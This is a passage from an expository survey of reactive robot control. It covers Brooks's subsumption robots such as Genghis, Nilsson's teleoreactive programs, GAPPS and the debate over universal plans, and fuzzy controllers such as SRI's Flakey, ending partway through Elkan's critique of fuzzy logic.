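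The Avoid machine shows how these steps fit together. It waits until it has both a desired heading and a force. The force comes from another machine, which treats every object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. Avoid adds this push to a pull along the desired heading and stores the sum. If the sum is too weak to produce a worthwhile movement, Avoid goes back to waiting. Otherwise, it sends a motor command in the direction of the sum.

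Messages travel along fixed wires, and the machines share no memory. Receivers do not acknowledge messages, and each input keeps only the latest one, so messages often get lost. A lost message does little harm if the sender soon sends a new one.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In *suppression*, a new wire joins the input of an existing machine. A message on the new wire replaces the usual input and blocks the old source for a set time. In *inhibition*, the new wire joins a machine's output, and a message on it blocks that output for a set time without replacing it.

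### An obstacle in the explorer's path

The 1986 robot had layers for avoiding, wandering and exploring. In the lowest layer, a machine called Collide stops forward motion if the sonar detects something dead ahead, and Runaway triggers a retreat when the total repulsive force calculated from nearby objects becomes significant. Turn and Forward drive the motors. The wandering layer adds two machines, Avoid and Wander, and Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds. The exploring layer picks out a corridor of free space, and its Pathplan machine sends headings that lead along it.

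Suppose the robot is driving along a corridor when somebody steps in front of it. Signals from different layers now compete at two places, and a third signal has no competitor:

| Where | Lower-layer signal | Higher-layer signal | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading input of Avoid | Wander's random heading | Pathplan's heading along the corridor | Pathplan's heading |
| Command input of Turn | Runaway's order to retreat | Avoid's adjusted heading | Avoid's heading |
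| Halt input of Forward | Collide's order to stop | none | Collide's order |

Collide stops the robot if the person is directly ahead. Turn ignores new commands during a movement. Once the robot is idle, Turn accepts Avoid's latest command rather than Runaway's, because Avoid's wire suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. Avoid's command is also more useful because it combines the person's position with the corridor's direction.

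Suppose the pull along the corridor is 1, and a person standing one metre away, 45° to the left, repels the robot with a force of 0.5. The two forces sum to a heading about 29° to the right of the corridor's direction. At two metres the push is a quarter as strong, and the robot turns less than 6°. It steers around the person while still making progress, although the exploring layer contains no code for getting around people.

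If the exploring layer crashes, it stops sending messages and its suppression of Wander expires. Random headings reach Avoid again, and the robot wanders safely. If the wandering layer crashes as well, Runaway's commands reach Turn, and the robot stands still until something approaches. Brooks counted this as a source of robustness, because a higher layer can take control only by sending replacement data.

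His argument covers layers that stop sending output, but a faulty Pathplan that kept sending the same wrong heading would block Wander for as long as it ran. Avoid and Collide would still protect the robot from collisions, but the robot would not return to useful wandering.

### What the first robot did

The physical robot was about 43 cm across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A computer elsewhere in the building did most of the processing. Brooks reported that the robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for several hours without hitting anything, although he noted that the moving obstacles had been kept slow. With only the lowest layer running, two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

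The exploring layer was unfinished. It was supposed to find corridors with stereo cameras, but in these runs a simpler sonar routine picked the most distant point in the room. When people walked in front of the robot, it detoured but still reached its original goal, sometimes by squeezing between closely spaced obstacles.

When a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, so the avoid machine sent no command and the robot stopped. Another machine in the program got the robot moving again by starting a search for a new corridor after a few seconds of idleness. It tested only for idleness, so the engineer did not need a special rule for unreachable goals. Members of this school called such behaviour *emergent*, meaning that it comes from several simple parts interacting with the surroundings and that no single part of the program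 describes it.

### Genghis

Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, applied the method to Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. Four small onboard processors ran the whole controller in about 1 kilobyte of working memory and 10 kilobytes of program memory. Brooks built the network of 57 machines in eight steps, and the robot had a working controller after each one.

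| Layer | Machines added | Running total | What the layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Each leg holds a set position |
| Walking | 20 | 32 | The legs lift and swing in sequence |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | A leg eases upwards when the load on it is too high |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | A leg that met resistance while swinging lifts higher on its next step |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | A front leg lifts higher after a whisker touches an obstacle |
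| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Force balancing switches off where it would worsen a steep tilt |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | The robot walks only when infrared sensors detect movement nearby |
| Steering | 1 | 57 | The robot turns towards the movement |

Walking depends mainly on a single machine that adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive, and nudges the legs until the sum is zero. If one leg lifts and swings 20° forward, the other five each swing 4° back. Their feet are on the ground, so they push the body forward, although no machine in the network contains an instruction to move it forward. A separate machine in the lifted leg suppresses the backward nudge, which would otherwise cancel the step. The last machine in this layer controls when the legs lift. Replacing it changes the gait. One version lifts three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds, and another lifts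 a single leg every 0.4 seconds.

Steering is also indirect. The added machine shortens the backward swing of the legs on the side where the infrared sensors detect movement. Together with the layers below, the machine let the robot follow a slow-walking person.

Brooks measured how steady the robot was during 12 seconds on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 cm high. Force balancing cut the standard deviation of the forward-and-back tilt from 3.592 to 2.325, and adding pitch stabilization cut it to 1.921. The standard deviation of the sideways tilt fell from 0.624 to 0.451 with force balancing and stayed about the same with pitch stabilization. These figures support the claim that each addition improved the robot, though only for one very simple obstacle course.

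The pitch layer corrected a fault that force balancing had introduced. On a steep tilt, the legs at the lower end carried the most load, and easing them upwards made the body sag further. Brooks left the force-balancing machines unchanged and added two machines that inhibit them when the tilt is too steep.

Genghis also used a safer form of suppression. On the earlier robot, one message could hold a wire for a long preset period. On Genghis, a message held it for only two ticks of a 0.04-second clock, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer's signals got through again in less than a tenth of a second.

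### Herbert

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, used the architecture for a harder task. His robot Herbert was meant to find soda cans in an office, pick them up and take them away. Its behaviours communicated largely through their effects on the world. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped, without a signal from the driving behaviours that a can was there. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so it would also grasp a can that somebody placed there.

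Gat considered Herbert's capabilities impressive even by the standards of 1998, and believed that no later subsumption robot had matched them. But he called the robot very unreliable, and knew of no record of it completing the whole task without a flaw. A chain of behaviours can be unreliable even if each one usually works. If finding, approaching, reaching, grasping and returning each succeeded nine times in ten, independently of one another, the whole task would succeed only 59% of the time. Retrying can raise that figure, as it does in a T-R program, but only if some behaviour responds to the failure.

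Gat compared Herbert with two small robots from the same period, Tooth and Rocky III. Tooth searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Both had layered controllers, but their higher layers supplied advice or input to the lower ones instead of overriding their results, as subsumption layers would. Gat reported dozens of trials without a failure. He acknowledged that Herbert was much more ambitious, because it had to find its cans with a camera and projected light, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Giving Tooth or Rocky III a new task also meant rewriting its program.

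### Writing the layers as rules

Wiring dozens of machines by hand is laborious, and Brooks soon wrote a compiler to do it. In his Behavior Language, the programmer writes rules that apply whenever a condition holds, such as "whenever an object is dead ahead, send a halt message", and groups related rules into behaviours. The compiler turns the rules into a network of machines that run in parallel. Behaviours can still suppress and inhibit one another's messages, but one behaviour cannot access another's internal workings.

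Gat's ALFA, from 1991, served a similar purpose. Its programs describe computing modules and the channels that carry values between them, and programmers can build up the modules in layers. According to Gat, most languages of this kind date from when robots could carry only very small processors, for which no other programming tools existed. By 1998, robot builders tended to write this level of control in C, an ordinary programming language.

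These rules look much like Nilsson's, and Nilsson stated in 1994 that subsumption programs translated readily into T-R programs. The exploring robot, for instance, might become:

```
something dead ahead  → turn away from it
corridor chosen       → drive along it, bending around obstacles
T                     → drive on a random heading, bending around obstacles
```

The list makes the order of priority easy to see, whereas in the network the order depends on where each wire ends. But the list has no place for Runaway, because its last rule always applies. In the network, Runaway keeps running underneath and takes over if Wander or Avoid stops. An interpreter that scans a single list has no such backup if it crashes.

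### Layers that failed to stay separate

In a 1991 report that Gat quotes at length, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had built a controller of this kind, wrote that its layers were not modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so the two could not be designed independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer avoids this problem only while the hardware stays the same and the layer has no undiscovered faults.

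In Genghis, the dependence arises because the steering machine writes a new limit for the backward swing directly into a register that belongs to the standing layer. If an engineer later changed how that register worked, steering could fail even though nobody had touched the steering code. *A Robot that Walks* demonstrates that engineers can add later layers without changing earlier ones. Hartley and Pipitone had difficulty changing an earlier layer without disturbing the later ones, and the paper does not demonstrate that this can be done.

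Brooks responded by reducing direct connections and letting behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful only in a few cases, because similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Stationary wheels, for instance, might mean that a robot had reached a can or that a chair was blocking it. The Behavior Language offers a better answer because it prevents one behaviour from accessing another's internals. Engineers can then rewrite those internals freely, as long as the behaviour's messages keep the same meaning.

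Hartley and Pipitone also objected that the ranking of behaviours was sometimes artificial, and that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one. The architecture allows such overrides. Nothing in the 1986 robot suppressed Collide's stop command, and Brooks gave Genghis a connection called *defaulting*, in which the older wire takes precedence over the new one. But the engineer then has to decide the priority at each junction, and a layer's position no longer shows which signal takes precedence.

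*Experiences with the subsumption architecture* describes a separate trial with a simulation tool built to explore the design's strengths and weaknesses. Work on two sample layers raised similar concerns about duplicated code, the complexity of large systems and the capacity for abstract reasoning.

### Tasks that need concepts

Hartley and Pipitone criticized subsumption as a way of engineering robots, while Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asked how much of intelligence it could explain. He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he agreed that a startling amount does not. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking or by trying it in a gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh called such activity *situation-determined*. A creature can act this way when it can perceive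 enough from where it stands to choose actions that have no irreversible bad effects later.

Many ordinary tasks do not meet that condition. Kirsh listed activities that depend on predicting other agents, on events beyond the senses, on following advice or a recipe, on solving problems, and on creativity. Someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups to bring and whether everything will stay on the tray on the way to the parlour. Reflexes might handle the pouring and stirring, but nobody can tell from looking at the cups how many people are waiting in another room.

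Kirsh argued that concepts help because a creature that has them can recognize the same object or property in different circumstances and reason about it when it is out of sight. Finite-state machines can store some information about the future, and he accepted that they might cope when the future depends simply on the present. He doubted that they could cope when one situation might develop in several ways that call for conflicting actions.

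Brooks's side mainly replied that retrieving memories and drawing inferences takes too long for most real activity. Kirsh pointed out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, so at least some use of concepts is fast. He conceded that nobody could settle the matter without knowing how long a particular creature takes to access its memory. Brooks's group also showed that layered behaviours could hold more knowledge than Genghis needed. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, for example, stored a map of landmarks in its behaviours.

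The successes of the 1986 robot and Genghis do not count against Kirsh's objection, because wandering, avoiding obstacles and following a warm body are all situation-determined. According to Gat, at least three groups working more or less independently around 1991 put a reactive controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a sequencer between them to choose which behaviours to run. One was the group of Connell, who built Herbert, and its sequencer was based on subsumption.

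Gat argued that even avoiding obstacles can require some memory. A sonar pulse that strikes a wall at an angle may bounce away instead of returning, so the wall disappears from the readings. A controller that relies only on its current readings may then drive into the wall. One that kept a record of the wall from a moment earlier could still turn away, but it would have to discard the record before it went out of date.

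## Controllers compiled from goals and plans

Brooks built his layers by hand, and Nilsson expected people to write T-R programs. Another group of researchers wanted people to state goals and leave the reactive program to a compiler. The compiler would reason before the robot ran, so the robot could still react quickly. Schoppers (1987) pointed out in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that only manual programming had produced reactive behaviour until then. Compilation also offered a new reason to trust a controller. Once someone has defined what "correct" means for a circuit, sound translation steps guarantee that the compiled program is correct.

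### Information in a circuit's state

Shakey's model consisted of logical statements, so its designers could look up what each one meant. A circuit contains only signals. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined what a machine knows by the correlation between its state and the state of its surroundings. Their approach, *situated automata*, treats the robot and its environment as two machines that affect each other. A variable $x$ in the robot carries the information that $p$ if $p$ is true in every possible world state that gives $x$ its current value. For a current state $s$,

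$$K(x,p) \text{ holds in } s \iff p \text{ is true in every } s' \text{ with } x(s') = x(s).$$

Suppose a one-bit variable *near* is 1 when the sonar detects an echo from less than half a metre away. If an object is ahead in every possible state where *near* is 1, then the value 1 carries the information that an object is ahead. Because sonar can miss an angled wall, the value 0 doesn't carry the information that the way is clear.

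Whatever $x$ carries must be true, because the current state is one of the states the definition covers. If $x$ carries both $p$ and "$p$ implies $q$", it also carries $q$. Rosenschein and Kaelbling noted that their definition satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even though the machine need not store any formulas.

A designer can therefore prove that a signal carries certain information, but only relative to a list of possible states. If the list leaves out false echoes, the robot may stop in an empty corridor even though the proof about *near* is valid. Kaelbling and Rosenschein pointed out in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* that the information also depends on the rest of the controller. A variable set when the robot shuts a door carries the information that the door is shut only if nothing can open the door without resetting the variable.

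Kaelbling and Rosenschein defined goals in the same terms. They called the robot's fixed top-level goal $N$, for "Nirvana", and said that $x$ has the goal $p$ if $x$ carries the information that $p$ implies $N$. If $x$ has the goal $q$ and carries the information that $p$ implies $q$, then it also carries the information that $p$ implies $N$, so it has the goal $p$ too. This justifies replacing a goal with a subgoal, which is the compiler's main operation.

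### GAPPS

Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, presented GAPPS, a language for the part of a controller that turns information into action. The programmer supplies a top-level goal and a set of goal-reduction rules, and the compiler turns them into condition-action pairs and then into a circuit. A goal can be to perform an action (*do*), to make a condition true (*ach*, for "achieve") or to keep it true (*maint*, for "maintain"). One of Kaelbling and Rosenschein's rules, slightly simplified, reduces the goal of being at a place $p$:

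```
ach at(p):
    if not facing p   →  ach facing(p)
    otherwise         →  ach moved-toward(p)
```

Suppose the robot has three outputs: left wheel speed, right wheel speed and speech. Two more rules reduce "facing" to the wheel speeds (−1, 1) and "moved-toward" to (1, 1). The compiler replaces each subgoal with the body of its rule until only *do* goals remain, and keeps the conditions it passes on the way:

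```
not facing p  →  (−1, 1, any)
facing p      →  ( 1, 1, any)
```

"Any" means that the goal does not constrain speech. A second goal, not to bother people, compiles to the single pair "always → (any, any, silent)". To build a program for both goals, the compiler combines every pair from one program with every pair from the other, joining their conditions and merging their actions. The result is the same two driving rules with "silent" as the third output. A complete program would also need a rule for stopping on arrival.

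The compiler can't merge two actions that require different values for the same output. A program for fetching a hammer and a program for fetching a saw may therefore have no action in common when the tools are in different rooms. The programmer then has to add a rule for the combined goal, such as getting the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

GAPPS can also rank goals. In one example, a robot has to avoid crashing, get a block into another room and, if possible, avoid bothering people. It pushes the block until the block gets stuck in a corner, where pushing would mean touching the wall. The circuit then drops the lowest-ranked goal, and the robot asks somebody to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot starts pushing again. The programmer didn't have to foresee this sequence of events.

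Kaelbling and Rosenschein reported a proof that the compiler's output always *weakly satisfies* the goal, which means that whenever a condition is true, its action "leads to" the goal. The guarantee doesn't cover situations in which no condition is true, where the circuit outputs an error signal. For a goal of achievement, an action counts as leading to the goal if it is consistent with the goal eventually coming true, so a robot that turned on the spot forever could pass this test at every moment. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledged this weakness but found it difficult to define progress in a way that suits every domain. Nilsson's regression property requires progress, but he left it to the programmer to ensure that a program has the property.

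### Universal plans

A GAPPS programmer specifies how to break goals down, whereas Schoppers wanted the user to supply only a goal condition and descriptions of the available actions, much as in STRIPS. His planner doesn't receive a starting state, so it can't produce a single fixed sequence of actions. Instead, it works out suitable reactions to the situations that might arise, which together form a *universal plan*. Schoppers also described this as a compact representation of every ordinary plan for the goal, with the environment determining which part the robot executes.

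Kaelbling and Rosenschein expressed the same kind of backward reasoning as a GAPPS rule. If an action would achieve the goal immediately, the robot should perform it; otherwise, it should try to reach a situation in which some action would. For the goal of having block A on B and B on C before time 2, the compiler produced five condition-action pairs. One puts A on B if B is already on C and both A and B are clear. Another allows the robot to take A off a finished tower before time 1, since there is still time to put it back, which makes the program easier to combine with other goals. The program has no entry for a tower with C on B and B on A, because rebuilding that tower takes three moves.

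### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that such tables become impossibly large in realistic domains, even with unlimited time to compile them. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to actions. He also assumed that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings determine the right action.

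With 20 yes-or-no sensors, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ situations. If the robot has four possible actions, each entry in the table takes two bits, so the whole table takes 2,097,152 bits, or about 2.1 million. A clever program might express the same table more briefly, but there are too few short programs to go round. The number of possible tables is

$$4^{2^{20}} = 2^{2{,}097{,}152},$$

while there are fewer than $2^b$ programs shorter than $b$ bits. Fewer than one table in a million can therefore have a program that is even 20 bits shorter than the table itself.

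Ginsberg counted logic gates instead of bits. He showed that there are at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits with $g$ two-input gates, $n$ sensors and $a$ output wires, and concluded that the number of gates a typical plan needs grows exponentially with the number of sensors. For 20 sensors and two output wires (enough to encode four actions), his formula gives nearly 59,000 gates. Each extra sensor roughly doubles the figure. Accepting approximately correct actions doesn't reduce the circuit's size much in general, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act has to be about as large.

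The argument concerns typical tables, so Ginsberg also had to explain why useful ones might be just as irregular. Schoppers had described a baby who knocks over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg imagined trying to stack two blocks while the baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on whose baby it is. He saw no reason to expect a short table for decisions that depend on so many details.

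He objected to doing without any reasoning at run time. He didn't claim that planning in advance for every reasonably likely event was impractical, and he accepted approximate universal plans for tasks such as locomotion and video games.

### Why useful tables can be small

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the same argument would imply that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image also needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too.

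Chapman supported this with Blockhead, a program for a problem that Ginsberg had considered too hard for universal plans, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Blockhead could copy any stack it was shown, in a world of 45 blocks with about $10^{56}$ arrangements, yet its central circuit had only 152 gates. The circuit moved a few markers around an image and received information only about the marked places. To find the bottom of a stack, for example, it moved a marker down one block at a time until the marker was in the table, then moved it back up one step. The circuit never distinguished between arrangements whose differences didn't matter to the current step.

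The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which found blocks by their labels, kept track of the markers, and read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had made a related complaint about Nilsson, who solved the fruitcake problem with special sensors that measured how much of the word was finished. Blockhead's visual operations were more general than those sensors, but they still handled much of the task. The markers also gave Blockhead a memory, so it wasn't a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense. Chapman, who was defending his own approach, agreed that many tasks require plans.

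Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a way to use more storage in exchange for faster reactions. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, disputed the count itself because real sensor readings aren't independent. If block A is on B, B can't be clear. He also showed that universal plans for a world of $N$ blocks grow only in proportion to $N^3$, although the number of states grows roughly as $N^N$. For nine blocks, $N^3$ is 729 and $N^N$ is about 387 million. Schoppers attributed the difference to variables that get their values while the robot is running, which let one rule apply to any block.

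T-R programs stay compact for the same reason. They bind parameters at run time, which Nilsson called a rudimentary form of planning. On a 100-by-100 grid, a controller with separate rules for each destination would need 10,000 versions of his three-rule *goto* program.

### What survived of the objection

These replies show that some useful controllers are small, but not that a compiler can always find a small one. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that it can't, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. For some families of planning problems, no universal plan whose size and running time are both polynomial in the problem's size can reach the goal from every situation in which the goal is reachable.

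Their proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. The robot's actions set each of $n$ variables to true or false and then mark the clauses of a formula that those values satisfy. The robot can reach its goal of marking every clause only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A small, fast universal plan would therefore provide a quick way to decide whether any such formula with $n$ variables can be satisfied, which theorists consider very unlikely to exist. The result holds even though no action in these problems undoes another, and it also holds for plans with variables of the kind Schoppers used.

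Dropping either requirement makes the task easy. A huge decision tree can store the right action for every situation and still find it quickly. A small program can run a complete planner at every step and use only the first action of each plan, though this may take far too long. Ginsberg was right that no general method can replace reasoning at run time with a compact table. But the proof doesn't apply to tasks with enough helpful structure, so Chapman, Schoppers and Nilsson were also right that particular tasks can have compact controllers.

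Where compiling every reaction is impractical, Kaelbling and Rosenschein proposed running a planner alongside the circuit and treating its output as another kind of perception. For example, a robot that has to be in a certain room by a certain time takes the first step of a plan if it has one. If it has no plan, it drives towards the room when time is short and otherwise waits for the planner.

### Learning from solved problems

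All these compilers depend on people for their rules or action descriptions. Nilsson suggested that a planner could build T-R trees, since its backward search from a goal produces the same structure. The planner could also extend a tree whenever the robot met a situation the tree didn't cover. Early work by his student Scott Benson indicated that planners could generate T-R programs effectively. Benson's later system, TRAIL (1995), learned descriptions of individual actions through inductive logic programming, which infers general logical rules from examples.

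In *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, Langley and Choi (2006) gave their system correct descriptions of the basic actions, and it learned how to combine them. Their *teleoreactive logic programs* contain concepts, which define conditions such as "clear", and skills, each meant to achieve a condition. If no skill fits the current goal, the system searches backwards from the goal for a solution. It then stores a new skill for each subgoal it achieves.

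Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and the goal is to clear A. The system must clear B before it can lift B off A, so it lifts C, puts it on the table to free the hand, and then lifts B. It learns four rules from this one solution. The rule for clearing a block includes making the block above it ready to lift, which includes clearing that block. The rule is therefore recursive, and the learned program works on a stack of any height.

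Langley and Choi tested the method in three simulated domains:

| Domain | Supplied beforehand | With learning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 30 blocks | 13 concepts, 4 basic skills | 99.5% solved, about 12 cycles | 82.6% solved, about 96 cycles without learning |
| FreeCell solitaire, 24 cards | 24 concepts, 12 basic skills | About 80% solved | About 50% solved without learning |
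| City driving, one right turn | 41 concepts, 19 basic skills | Almost no planning after a few trials | Substantial planning on the first trial |

The Blocks World figures are averages over 200 runs in which the problems grew from 5 to 30 blocks, so they show that skills learned on small problems carried over to larger ones. The results were less regular in FreeCell, where problems with 20 cards often required moves between columns that hadn't come up before. At that level the learning system did no better than the other system, but it used what it had learned there on the 24-card problems. The driving test covered a single manoeuvre, although the learned program also seemed to work on streets with more lanes.

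Langley and Choi argued that a learned skill achieves its goal if it runs to completion, provided that the action descriptions are accurate and nothing interferes. But they didn't guarantee that it can run to completion. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the system learned skills that worked in only about half of runs. In the others, it moved the smallest disk to the wrong peg and eventually failed. It also couldn't learn to build a tower from an arbitrary list of blocks, which Nilsson's handwritten *maketower* does in five rules.

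## Fuzzy rule controllers and the trade-off between readability and accuracy

In the rule lists and compiled circuits of the earlier schools, every condition is either true or false. A robot that swerves whenever an obstacle is closer than 70 cm will drive straight at 71 cm and turn hard at 69 cm. Fuzzy controllers avoid this jump by using conditions that can be partly true, so an engineer can write rules in the graded terms an operator would use, such as "if the obstacle is near, turn sharply".

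Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, thought a small set of "intuitive rules" could control a device, as Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?* recounts. Ebrahim Mamdani was applying the idea to a simple industrial process by 1974, and during the 1980s manufacturers in Japan and elsewhere built fuzzy controllers into vacuum cleaners, microwave ovens and video cameras. The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* attributes their popularity to their smooth behaviour and to rules that people can read easily enough to build a controller by trial and error. Nilsson also suggested fuzzy versions of his T-R trees.

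### From a distance to a turn

A *membership function* gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a word fits a reading. Congdon, Huber and colleagues (1993), in *CARMEL vs. Flakey*, describe the one that a robot called Flakey used for "close". It is 1 for obstacles up to 400 mm away and 0 beyond 1,000 mm, and it falls steadily in between:

$$\text{near}(d) = \frac{1000 - d}{600} \quad \text{for } 400 \le d \le 1000.$$

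An obstacle 640 mm away is therefore "near" to degree 0.6. If "far" is the opposite of "near", the obstacle is also "far" to degree 0.4. These degrees express only how well each word fits the distance. They are not probabilities, since the robot may know the distance exactly.

Suppose the controller has two rules:

```
obstacle is near  →  turn 30°
obstacle is far   →  turn 0°
```

Each rule *fires* to the degree that its condition holds, so here both fire at once. The controller then combines their conclusions into one command. The simplest method is a weighted average. If rule $i$ fires to degree $w_i$ and calls for a turn of $u_i$, the output is

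$$u = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0}{0.6 + 0.4} = 18°.$$

The turn grows from 0° at 1,000 mm to 9° at 820 mm, 18° at 640 mm and 30° at 400 mm. A sonar error of 20 mm changes the turn by only 1°, but the same error near a fixed threshold could change it by the full 30°.

A rule can also have several conditions. The usual convention takes the smallest degree for "and", the largest for "or", and 1 minus the degree for "not". If an obstacle is near on the left to degree 0.6 and another is near on the right to degree 0.3, then "near on the left and not near on the right" holds to degree min(0.6, 1 − 0.3) = 0.6.

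In many controllers, the conclusions are also graded words. "Turn sharply" might fit a turn of 30° completely and other angles less well, down to 0 at 15° and 45°. "Go straight" might have the same triangular shape, centred on 0°. In one common method, the controller cuts off the top of each triangle at the degree to which its rule fired, 0.6 and 0.4 here, lays the two shapes side by side and finds the centre of their combined area. The areas are 12.6 and 9.6, so the answer is $12.6 \times 30 / 22.2$, or about 17°. This last step, which turns graded conclusions into a single number for the motors, is called *defuzzification*. This method and the weighted average usually give similar answers, but the weighted average is easier to check by hand.

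Averaging the rules' outputs can cause a collision that each rule alone would have avoided. If a box is directly ahead and two rules fire equally, one to turn 30° left and the other 30° right, the average is 0° and the robot drives into the box. A reader who checks the rules one at a time could easily miss this fault.

### Sugeno's car and SRI's Flakey

Michio Sugeno was among the first to apply fuzzy rules to a vehicle. Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige (1993), in *A Fuzzy Controller for Flakey, An Autonomous Mobile Robot*, cite his 1985 paper with M. Nishida, *Fuzzy Control of a Model Car*. In 1989, Sugeno and other colleagues published *Fuzzy Algorithmic Control of a Model Car by Oral Instructions*. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, cites the 1989 paper as a good example of the standard design, in which a short, flat list of rules links sensor readings directly to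 control settings.

Flakey was a robot about a metre tall, with two driven wheels and twelve sonar sensors. It had been running since 1985 at SRI, where Shakey was built. Ten times a second it evaluated all its rules and merged their conclusions. In one example from Congdon and colleagues, "turn left 10 degrees" has a weight of 0.6 and "turn right 4 degrees" a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is 5.3° to the left, which they report as 5°.

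The SRI team grouped the rules into behaviours. Protect, which needed only four rules, slowed the robot and turned it sharply towards open space when an obstacle was very close. Deflect handled more distant obstacles with gentler turns and no braking. Together they made up Avoid Obstacles, which the team combined with Go Forward to produce Wander.

Saffiotti and colleagues wanted the robot to pursue a goal and react to unexpected obstacles in one smooth sequence of movements, so they gave each behaviour a weight that depended on the context. For example, if "approaching an obstacle" holds to degree 0.75, the avoiding behaviour has a weight of 0.75 and the goal-seeking behaviour might get the remaining 0.25. If the first calls for 20° to the right and the second for 4° to the left, the robot turns 14° to the right. As it passes the obstacle, the degree falls towards 0 and the goal-seeking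 behaviour gradually regains control. In Brooks's networks, by contrast, a suppressing signal replaces the lower layer's signal completely. Musto (1993), in *A fuzzy controller for Flakey, the robot*, called this context-dependent blending the key to reliable operation in an unstructured environment.

### The 1992 competition

Flakey's best-documented test was the robot competition that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in San Jose in July 1992. It had three stages of up to 20 minutes each, in an octagonal arena about 21 metres across with boxes for obstacles. Flakey came second overall, behind CARMEL, a University of Michigan robot that used no fuzzy rules.

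| Stage | Flakey | CARMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Roam without hitting obstacles or people | 2nd; no contact, at 200 mm per second | 3rd; touched two obstacles and grazed a judge, at 300 mm per second |
| Find and visit ten poles | 3rd; eight poles in 20 minutes | 1st; ten poles in under 10 minutes |
| Revisit three poles in a set order | 4th; about 11 minutes | 1st; about 3 minutes |

The first stage tested the fuzzy rules most directly, since the judges tried to surprise and trap the robots. One judge called Flakey the "only robot felt I could sit or lie down in front of", and then did so. Congdon and colleagues, who came from both teams, credited the fuzzy rules with Flakey's reliability and smoothness. But they judged that CARMEL moved even more smoothly and much faster, so smooth movement evidently doesn't require fuzzy rules. CARMEL summarized its sonar readings as a panorama of peaks and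 valleys and steered for a valley near its goal. Its collisions can also be explained without reference to fuzzy rules, since its team had expected moving obstacles to be harmless and had tuned the robot accordingly.

Flakey's later results depended little on its movement rules. It recognized poles only at short range, so it had to explore more, and it found its way by following the walls. It also entered one pole in two local maps and counted it twice. Saffiotti reported that Flakey had planned and carried out journeys through an unmodified office during normal working hours, using only a sparse map.

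With help from existing office navigation code, the SRI team wrote and debugged half a dozen complex movement routines in less than a month, which supports the claim that fuzzy behaviours are quick to write. Tuning the fuzzy conditions took more work. It was the most critical part of the job, and the team did it mainly by experiment. The sonars' blind spots on the diagonals made it harder. Congdon and colleagues also found Flakey's behaviour harder to predict and debug than CARMEL's, because Flakey's modules ran in parallel while CARMEL's followed a strict hierarchy. Although each of Flakey's rules was a plain English sentence, the robot's movement at any moment depended on several rules whose weights kept changing.

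### Elkan's argument

Charles Elkan of the University of California, San Diego, doubted that fuzzy logic was the reason fuzzy controllers succeeded. He first presented his argument in a 1993 conference paper, and the magazine *IEEE Expert* published a revised version in 1994 with replies from other researchers.

He started with a theorem that assumes the usual conventions for "and", "or" and "not", and also that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. In ordinary logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B", since both mean "if A, then B". But if A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4, the first statement is true to degree $1 - \min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8$ and the second to degree $\max(0.4, \min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6$. To avoid such contradictions, the degree of B must equal either the degree of A or 1 minus it, which leaves only two possible truth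 values instead of a continuum.

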